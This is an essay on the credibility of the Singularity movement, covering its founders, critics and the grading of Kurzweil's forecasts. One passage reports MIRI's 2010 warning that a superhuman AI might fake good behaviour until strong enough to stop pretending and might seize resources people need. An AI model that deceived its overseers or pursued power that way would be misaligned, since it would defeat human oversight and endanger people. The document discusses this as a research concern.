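# The credibility of the Singularity movement: its critics, its leaders' replies, and public trust in technology forecasters

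## What the Singularity movement is, and what it means to question its credibility

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. The Singularity movement is made up of people and organisations that expect this period and try to hasten it, shape it or prevent disaster during it. The movement grew up in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s around a few writers, a small charity, an annual conference and much online debate. Critics have disputed its forecasts and reasoning from early on. They have also called its organisations insular, meaning they take ideas, staff and feedback mainly from people who already agree, and some have called them cult-like.

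### People, organisations and dates

The central idea is older than the movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

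Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the word "Singularity" for what would follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge saw four possible routes: AI programs, computer networks that "wake up", close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. To make the dates clear, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and nothing would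 ever "wake up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045.

By then the movement had an organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to believe that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to working out how to make a superhuman AI safe.

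In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute ran every year until 2012. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that a Singularity is plausible, spoke at the last one. In September 2008 Kurzweil, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others founded Singularity University, which offered a nine-week graduate programme and short courses for executives. NASA (2009) announced that the university would rent space at the agency's Ames research centre in California.

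The two organisations had similar names but different aims. In December 2012, Singularity University bought the Summit from the institute (Singularity University, 2012). As part of the deal, the institute agreed to give up its name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said the change was meant to avoid "brand confusion". Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

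Both critics and the Singularity Institute have used the word "movement". In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director wrote that it had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the Summit, the online forum LessWrong and other programmes, to gather supporters and a pool of possible researchers.

### Two strands under one name

Kurzweil's strand of the movement is optimistic and based on trends. He holds that technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps produce the next (his "law of accelerating returns"), and that extending these trends can therefore show roughly when machines will match people. Yudkowsky's strand is based on the feedback loop that Good described, and its adherents expect a superhuman AI to be dangerous unless its builders first solve some hard problems.

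Yudkowsky explained why they conflict in a 2007 essay for what is now MIRI. In the strong form of his own view, each improvement that an AI makes to itself sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If that average is 0.5, one initial improvement leads to a half, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If it is 1.2, the total after twenty rounds is about 187 and still climbing. Such progress would run at the speed of transistors and depart from any curve based on decades of human engineering. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 is therefore denying the explosion, whether or not they use the word Singularity. Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing these positions together.

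Yudkowsky (2002) had made the same complaint more heatedly five years earlier in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message to a mailing list. He recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. By his account, Kurzweil replied that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil wanted only to predict the Singularity, not to influence it, because admitting that human choices mattered would weaken the case that it was inevitable. This is a rival's side of the quarrel, but the difference in purpose is real, because a charity that exists to change the outcome cannot also hold that the outcome is fixed.

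By 2010 the difference was part of the institute's official position. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote for the institute that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight and that no hardware trend would solve. They warned that an AI with almost any goal, even one without malice, would have a use for the energy and materials that people need to live. It might also imitate good behaviour until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. The institute's answer was "Friendly AI", a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it rewrites itself.

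Outsiders often missed all of this. George Dvorsky, a sympathetic futurist, wrote in *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil* (2010) that Kurzweil had become synonymous with the Singularity, so people who disliked him dismissed everyone else's work along with his. The science journalist John Horgan, a critic, interviewed Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads in 2008. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan conceded that the conversation had gone badly "because I assumed he was a disciple of Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil". This time he asked how the two differed, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from humans merging with machines, and thought it false to tell people that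 the world was on course for wonderful times. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

Horgan's mistake was natural, and the institute had done a good deal to encourage it. It had named itself after the Singularity, and Kurzweil spoke at all seven of its Summits. In the 2002 message, Yudkowsky even counted the confusion as a likely benefit, since people whom Kurzweil had interested might search for the word and find the Singularity Institute. But the mistake matters for judging credibility. We learn little about Yudkowsky's warning if one of Kurzweil's predictions fails to come true by its date, and we can't conclude that superhuman AI would be dangerous just because Kurzweil's curves hold up.

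### The forecast, the argument and the conduct of the group

Critics of the movement may question its forecasts, its arguments or its conduct. A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when, and the way to test it is to wait. An argument is a set of reasons for expecting something, and the test is whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows. Conduct includes how a group spends money, treats dissent and responds to criticism. A failure in one of these does not imply a failure in the others. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but that does not refute his argument about machines that design machines, because the argument contains no date. Likewise, a charity may be right or wrong about AI however well it is run.

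The institute was cautious about forecasting. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades. Yudkowsky was more willing to forecast in conversation. In the transcript of MIRI's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, recorded a couple of years after the Horgan interview, he made the loose but checkable forecast that a self-improving AI would arrive in one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side of that".

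Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, criticizing both the reasoning behind it and people's motives for believing it. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether a self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion depends on facts about algorithms, and some people will be escapist either way. Their escapism is therefore weak evidence against an explosion. Suppose the idea would attract escapist followers with a probability of 90% if an explosion is coming and 95% if it is not. Someone who thought an explosion was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 49% after learning that such followers exist.

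Laypeople often judge the group, largely because the other two tests are out of their reach. A forecast for 2045 can't be checked in time to help anyone deciding today whether to donate or to worry. The argument depends on quantities such as k, which nobody had measured when these disputes began, and even specialists could not settle it by talking. Scott Aaronson, then an assistant professor at MIT and an expert on the theory of computation, told Yudkowsky that a few thousand years seemed a more reasonable estimate for superhuman AI. When pressed for his reasons, he largely agreed that the number expressed how hard the problem felt to him. Yudkowsky called such disputes a "battle of the priors", in which most of what each side knows is difficult to put into words. Aaronson then asked himself, as a layperson might, whether he should change his estimate simply because people whose judgment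 he respected expected AI within decades, but he had not yet found a compelling enough reason to do so.

Aaronson was weighing up deference, which means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without checking the argument. Yudkowsky is right that a group's manners are almost no evidence about algorithms. But a person who cannot check the algorithms is relying on the group's honesty and care, as a patient relies on a surgeon's, so it matters whether the group admits errors, listens to outsiders and describes its opponents fairly. Bad conduct is a reason to give less weight to what a group says, but not to believe the opposite.

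### How to grade a forecast

Four terms from the study of forecasting make it possible to say more exactly what a good or bad prediction is.

*Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it rains on only forty, the forecaster is overconfident. Judging calibration takes many predictions. Good said "more probable than not" only once, so we cannot tell from one miss whether he was overconfident or unlucky.

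The *Brier score* of a prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by always answering 50%. If we read Good's phrase as 60%, his prediction scores 0.36.

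Checking a prediction requires a *resolution rule*, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the prediction came true. For example, "It will be a hot summer" can be checked if it is restated as "The thermometer at the airport will pass 30°C on at least ten days between June and August". Vinge named the years for his prediction, which has until the end of 2030 to come true, but he gave no test for greater-than-human intelligence. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity", while adding that there was no single decisive tipping point. A reader who disagrees with him has no agreed test to settle the question.

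Taking the *outside view* means judging a claim by how similar claims have fared rather than by its own details. If a builder has a convincing schedule for finishing a kitchen in six weeks, but the builder's last ten kitchens took twelve weeks each, a customer taking the outside view plans for twelve. Vinge knew that his own forecast could be judged this way, and reported the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues responded to the same worry by arguing that past underestimates of the difficulty "do not guarantee that AI will never succeed", and pointed to larger datasets, better algorithms and more money than earlier researchers had.

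The reply has some force, because many inventions were repeatedly predicted too early before they finally arrived. In his conversation with Aaronson, Yudkowsky showed how a simple outside view can go wrong, using the rule that a project will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. AI research was then about fifty years old, so the rule implied another fifty years. But if AI did arrive on that schedule, someone who applied the rule two days beforehand would still expect to wait a hundred years.

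## Kurzweil's argument and his critics, 2000 to 2011

Kurzweil's forecast also rests on an outside view. He looked at how computers had improved over a century, extended the curve and read off a date, rather than starting from the difficulty of building a thinking machine. Between 2000 and 2011, critics attacked almost every step of this argument, and Kurzweil answered many of them at length.

### From cheaper computing to a date

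In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with each stage arriving sooner than the last. He adds that successful technologies attract more money, which speeds up their development further. He estimates that the overall rate of progress is doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

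In Kurzweil's mathematical model of computing, the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, like money at compound interest. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which also rises exponentially, and calls the result double exponential growth. If spending doubles every ten years and knowledge initially grows by 5% a year, knowledge will be growing by 10% a year after one decade and by 20% after two.

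The model assumes that returns never diminish. If later discoveries were harder to use, so that computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, then with constant spending knowledge would grow roughly with the square of the time elapsed. It would quadruple between year 10 and year 20, but would not quadruple again until year 40. Much of the later dispute was about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

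Kurzweil's evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off near its limits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

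Four past handovers do not guarantee a fifth, so "law" is a strong word for this pattern. The pattern did have a mechanism, since engineers look harder for a replacement when they can see a technology's limits approaching. A small example comes from 2005, when a reader of an economist's blog pointed out that chips could no longer run much faster than 4 GHz without melting. Manufacturers had begun to put several processors on one chip instead, which kept performance rising, but only for programs that could split up their work.

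Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. His curve implied that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. The date is not very sensitive to the capacity estimate. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a hundred times too low would delay the date by less than seven years.

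Kurzweil said that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". For the software, he preferred to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out what each region does, and copying its methods. He also described another route, in which neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) would learn to understand text and then read "all of the world's literature". The software is the weak step in his argument with either route. Extrapolating from improvements in scanners can show when people will see every connection in a brain, but not when they will understand what those connections do.

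### Whether software keeps pace with hardware

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, disputed this step. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described a set of beliefs among his colleagues that he called "cybernetic totalism". One was that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. Lanier answered that the "Great Shame" of his field was its failure to write much better software as computers got faster.

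Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken an hour, but now it ran overnight on a far more powerful machine. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Disks had also grown faster than the connections that read them, and large programs accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly. Above all, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Lanier was unsure whether programmers or software itself was at fault. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work to keep the computers running.

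In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one misses the long-term trend. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. He invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer, and noted that speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while a much better program with 100,000 words cost $50 by 2001. He also estimated that programmers' productivity was doubling every six years, while the price-performance of processors was doubling every year.

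These comparisons are a good answer to the complaint that software was getting worse, which Lanier had already admitted was not entirely fair. They are a weaker answer to his main point, because Kurzweil's own figures show the gap that worried Lanier. Over thirty years, a six-year doubling time multiplies productivity by 32, while a one-year doubling time multiplies hardware performance by about a billion.

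Kurzweil had a better answer on brittleness. In his own field, pattern recognition, programs organised themselves around data, so they could become more complex without a programmer writing every rule. Lanier had mocked this hope, imagining colleagues running a neural network on Linux and waiting for Moore's law to make it big and fast enough for "a moment of insight". He objected that in every system we know, the layers that change quickly cannot change very much. But Kurzweil was closer to right on this question, because neural networks that grew with the hardware produced the great advances in AI of the following decades.

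Elsewhere in the exchange, Kurzweil changed the subject. Lanier had asked whether Kurzweil's "exponential theory of history" relied on choosing points that fitted the curve. Kurzweil asked whether any calculating device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. None did, but the choice of points matters most for his longer curve, which depends on judging the Cambrian explosion, the wheel and the World Wide Web to be comparable steps. Lanier had also argued that a computer can pass for human if people lower themselves to its level, as when they take out unnecessary loans to get a better score from credit-rating software. Kurzweil replied, correctly, that the annual contest was not a full Turing test (a test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person in conversation), but he did not address Lanier's point about people.

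### What cheap computing does to an economy

In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) took Moore's law seriously and asked what would follow from it. He found Kurzweil unconvincing on biotechnology and nanotechnology, and saw rapid progress only in computing. As an example of slow progress elsewhere, he noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to cross the ocean, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time.

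Twenty years of doubling every two years makes computing about a thousand times cheaper. Computers might then go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Or digital methods might take over more kinds of work, as they had in photography and music, and those kinds of work would then improve as fast as computing does. Quiggin noted that technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, at least for what people could digitise.

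The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a thousandth of its old level, people spend the same amount as before at an elasticity of exactly 1, about four times as much at 1.2, and about a quarter as much at 0.8. Steady growth of 3% a year in the whole economy therefore needs an elasticity very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He judged the elasticity to be a little above 1. He was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of explosive growth was worth planning for.

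Kurzweil partly answered this in his reply to Lanier, where he wrote that transport had stalled because communication now met many of the needs that people once travelled for. That may explain why transport stalled, but it doesn't show whether cheap computing will spread through the rest of the economy. So far, the growth figures have supported Quiggin's caution. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* that between 2002 and 2024 the American economy grew by more than 3.5% in only two years, 2004 and 2021, and that Kurzweil conceded a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

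On 19 October 2026 Quiggin republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), adding that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The title is firmer than the review supports, because the review gives a condition for explosive growth and contains little about when AI will surpass people. He was more careful when he posted the review again six weeks later. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) wrote that AI would take over the economy if super-intelligent agents became a reality. Otherwise it might transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely alone, and investors would then lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, "but no one can tell for sure".

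### Whether an exponential curve can point to a date

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, praised Kurzweil's book on its cover as one that demanded an informed response, and later wrote one himself. *The Singularity Is Always Near* argued that the Singularity is an illusion of perspective. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Drawn on an ordinary scale, it always seems to shoot upwards at its latest point, but ten years later that point looks flat and a new one looks vertical. Someone drawing the graph in 1800 would also have concluded that the Singularity was just arriving.

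Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event", and said he had never meant a point of infinite growth. But he argued that smooth growth can transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a graph but had far larger consequences.

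This does answer the objection. A savings account that earns 5% a year has no special point on its curve, but its balance will still reach the price of a house in a particular year. Kurzweil similarly gets his date by comparing the curve with something outside it, the capacity of the brain, so the date is only as reliable as that comparison.

The two men also argued about a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the gaps between great events against how long ago they happened, with both scales logarithmic. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line and found that it put the Singularity in the present. Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid", and he was right, because a scale that counts back from today will always end at today. For the same reason, the chart can't be used to predict a future event. As Kurzweil said, it shows only that past changes came faster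 and faster.

Kelly also objected that we merely assume human minds could set off an intelligence explosion. He said some minds may be able to imagine a different intelligence without being able to build one, while others may be able to build a copy of themselves but nothing much smarter. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the thumbs and larger brains that technology requires, whereas people had already modelled parts of the brain. That is evidence that people can copy some of what a brain does, but it does not settle whether they can start a chain of improvements that keeps going.

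Kelly also thought that nobody living through such a change would notice it, and he still thinks so. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that in September 2026, after Altman had announced a singularity, Kelly said language had been one too, though no caveman had announced it.

### How far away the goal is

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson (2008) agreed with Kurzweil that ending disease and death would be good, and that machines should have rights if they asked for them with wit and originality. But he saw no reason to expect a Singularity by 2045, or even by 2300.

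Aaronson's main reason came from his work in theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem precisely and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that must be answered first, and to avoid guessing how long the full solution will take. Aaronson added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. He had also worked on AI, including a team of football-playing robots at Cornell, from which he learned little about intelligence. If forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

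Yudkowsky replied on Aaronson's blog that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. His example was heavier-than-air flight, which still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. This is a good reply to Aaronson's guess that AI was millennia away, and it counts equally against anyone who is sure that AI is near. Events have since gone against Aaronson's guess. Even in the more modest of Quiggin's two outcomes for 2026, AI radically changes coding and mathematics.

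Aaronson also doubted that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to people. Beyond a certain threshold, all computers can run the same programs, only faster or slower. He supposed that minds might be similar, so that people could follow a faster mind by replaying its history in slow motion. Even if that is possible in principle, a person would need about 27 years to follow one day in the life of a mind that ran 10,000 times faster.

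Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, questioned the idea of general intelligence. He expected specialised programs to beat any general one in the marketplace, because modern economies reward specialists and computers had taken over human skills one at a time, starting with arithmetic. He also pointed out that a learning program needs an accurate simulation of whatever it is learning about, which nobody has for most of the real world, and that all exponential growth eventually runs into physical limits.

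Kurzweil's 2001 essay accepted that limits exist but calculated that computing would not come near them in this century, which is enough to defend a forecast for 2045. That answer does not address specialisation, the more original objection. Evidence on specialisation came later, when AI developers found that they could train one large model on text and use it for programming, mathematics and conversation. Specialised programs survive, but they have not outcompeted general ones as Szabo expected them to. Much of the general models' training also needed no simulation of the world, because people had already written so much about it.

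### Kurzweil's manner of reply

Kurzweil gave his critics more space than most forecasters do. His website published Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001) with a link to his own response. Chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near* then sorted the objections into fourteen criticisms, including those "from Malthus" (exponential trends cannot last), "from software", "from the complexity of neural processing" and "from theism". Lanier's complaints of 2000 reappear there under headings such as software stability, software responsiveness and "lock-in", the tendency of old systems to block new ones.

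A catalogue also makes it easy to answer a general type of objection instead of a critic's more specific one. The New Atlantis (2009) covered a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in which Kurzweil replied to his critics. He listed things that people had once said computers could never do and that computers now did. He dismissed such doubts as the "argument from incredulity", which treats a person's failure to imagine something as evidence against it. The reporter accepted the point but complained that Kurzweil was picking "really low-hanging fruit" and did not engage his smartest critics.

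The complaint was fair. Lanier, on how software scales, and Quiggin, on demand, each described a mechanism that might slow progress, so the label does not fit them as it would someone who says without giving a reason that no machine will ever write a good poem. Another weakness of lists of defeated sceptics is that they leave out the sceptics who were right. Many ambitious projects, unlike the genome project, did not finish on time.

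Kurzweil also tended to tell critics that they had not understood his writing or talks. He said that Lanier had "only picked up on half" of his talk and that Kelly had oversimplified his analysis of the brain. He made this criticism most forcefully against his best-known opponent.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves returned to the question of software in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in the science of "every facet of the human brain". They expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the "complexity brake". Understanding the brain's structure, they wrote, "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage that The Dish reprinted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). In Kurzweil's model, each new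 piece of knowledge would then contribute less than the one before, as in the square-root case above.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (AI Impacts, 2015), by a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes the full argument. Allen saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI and thought all of them unlikely to succeed by 2045. Scientists might understand the brain in detail, but their progress was irregular and did not seem to be accelerating. Engineers might duplicate a brain from scans, but to complete the model they would need to know how its parts behave. Or researchers might build something equivalent from scratch, but AI seemed far from that and was not improving exponentially. AI Impacts judged that Allen had offered too little evidence to settle the matter, which would require measuring how fast brain science and AI were progressing and how far they had to go.

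Others questioned whether understanding was necessary. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Cannon (2011) replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one reader thought Allen was too concerned with replicating human intelligence. Allen had said that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The reader guessed that human-level AI would not be far off once a program could make that kind of inference, as chatbots now routinely do.

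Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week after the article, in *Kurzweil responds*. He opened by saying that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not respond to the book's arguments. The complaint had some merit. The book has a chapter on the software of human intelligence, and it discusses criticisms about both software and the complexity of the brain. A critic who skips that material may repeat an objection that Kurzweil has already answered. But whether Allen had read the book does not affect whether the complexity brake is real, and the essay he cited is Kurzweil's own statement of the disputed law.

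Kurzweil had argued to both Lanier and Kelly that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which holds only some 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that engineers must specify every connection by hand. It is a weaker answer to Allen, because a short design can still be hard to work out.

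Fifteen years later, the dispute looks different from how either side saw it. AI advanced by the route that Allen and Greaves had treated as least connected with neuroscience, building something from scratch. Developers trained larger neural networks on more text with more computing power, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that brain science moves slowly, but they were wrong to expect AI to be held back in a similar way.

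Kurzweil's argument has held up better, though not for the reason he stressed most. He was right that falling computing costs would matter enormously and that self-organising programs could avoid much of the difficulty of writing intelligence by hand. But the advances did not come from his preferred plan, which was to scan the brain and copy its methods. They were much closer to the other route in his 2001 essay, neural networks that read the world's literature. That essay was the only work of his that Allen had cited, and he could have quoted the passage in reply.

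## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have been graded

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil wrote down hundreds of predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short statements about computers, schools, medicine, war and the arts. After 2009 had passed, Kurzweil found 86% of the predictions for that year correct or nearly so. Volunteers who graded the same predictions put the figure at 42% or lower.

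### Kurzweil's score for 2009

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who seemed to admire Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when his book contained 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 would come true within a few years, 3 were partly correct, 2 were about ten years off, and 1 was wrong, though he said he had meant it as a joke. If the first two groups count as successes, he scored 102 out of 108, or 94%.

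Kurzweil (2010) published the full review he had promised, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded 147 predictions for 2009 under ten headings and gave his evidence for each. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, so 127 out of 147 (86%) were correct or essentially correct. His earlier count, which gave 94%, covered the same book and year, so the drop came from how he divided up the text and judged the pieces.

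Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. One disputed prediction was for a supercomputer in 2009 that could perform 20 million billion operations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. IBM was building one for 2012 that would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest machine of 2010. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it a few years off. The two descriptions are compatible, because if speeds double every year, a machine with one-eighth of the predicted speed is only three years behind.

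John Rennie (2010), a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, attacked the record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* before the full review was out. He thought Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality and most of the other predictions had too many loopholes to fail. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, that was false. If he meant that phones and other small devices would do some of a computer's work, it was already happening, since BlackBerry smartphones and pocket versions of Windows had been on sale for at least three years. Rennie made a similar point about Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 prediction of a public online world, noting that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

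Rennie also found that Kurzweil was inconsistent about how literally to read his predictions. Kurzweil complained of "myopic" interpretations of his words, but when someone said that eyeglass displays had not arrived, he replied that he had never written that they would be common. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were common, as he had predicted. Rennie cited a market survey that expected such chips to make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's own review contains a similar forecast of 6% for 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the chips being "commonly used" in 2009.

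Kurzweil objected to Rennie's article, especially to the word "foolproof". The magazine then admitted that an editor had inserted the word without Rennie's knowledge. Kurzweil was right to complain about the word, but Rennie's examples did not depend on it.

### The volunteers' grades

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Of the eighteen people who volunteered, nine submitted grades. Each graded statements in a different random order, as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer graded all 172, and the nine made 531 judgements in total.

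Armstrong instructed graders to give Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but to be strict about wording. They had to decide what a word such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Graders were not to penalize easy predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

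Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that graders rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true in 42% of their judgements and false or weakly false in 46%. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, but its members chose which statements to grade, so their result deserves less weight. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

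In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. The results were much worse, with about half of the judgements rating a statement plainly false.

| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
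| Kurzweil, full review | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Armstrong also published the average grade and the amount of disagreement for every 2019 statement in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, which they rated false, including one predicting a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. They gave the best marks to a prediction that a human underclass would still exist, followed by one that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

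Much of the gap of more than forty percentage points comes from the choice of resolution rule. The volunteers could also have been wrong about the facts, though unfamiliarity with new gadgets alone could not explain so large a gap. One LessWrong reader suggested that they might not know how far the newest gadgets had spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether their grades changed. That would have been a useful check, because Kurzweil's review includes many product launches that a casual grader could easily have missed.

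### One prediction under two rules

Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers in 2009 would "not have keyboards". A household that year might have owned a laptop, two ordinary mobile phones, a music player and a digital camera.

Under a generous rule, any portable device with a processor counts as a portable computer. The household has five, and only the laptop has an alphabetic keyboard, so 80% lack one and the prediction is correct. Kurzweil graded it this way, and pointed out that the original passage was about devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions.

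A stricter rule counts only what people in 1999 would have called a portable computer. By that rule, the household's only portable computer is the laptop, which has a keyboard, so the prediction is false. Armstrong's volunteers and readers disagreed in the same way. One volunteer listed the prediction among those that seemed obviously true, while a reader objected that notebooks have keyboards and still outsold tablets.

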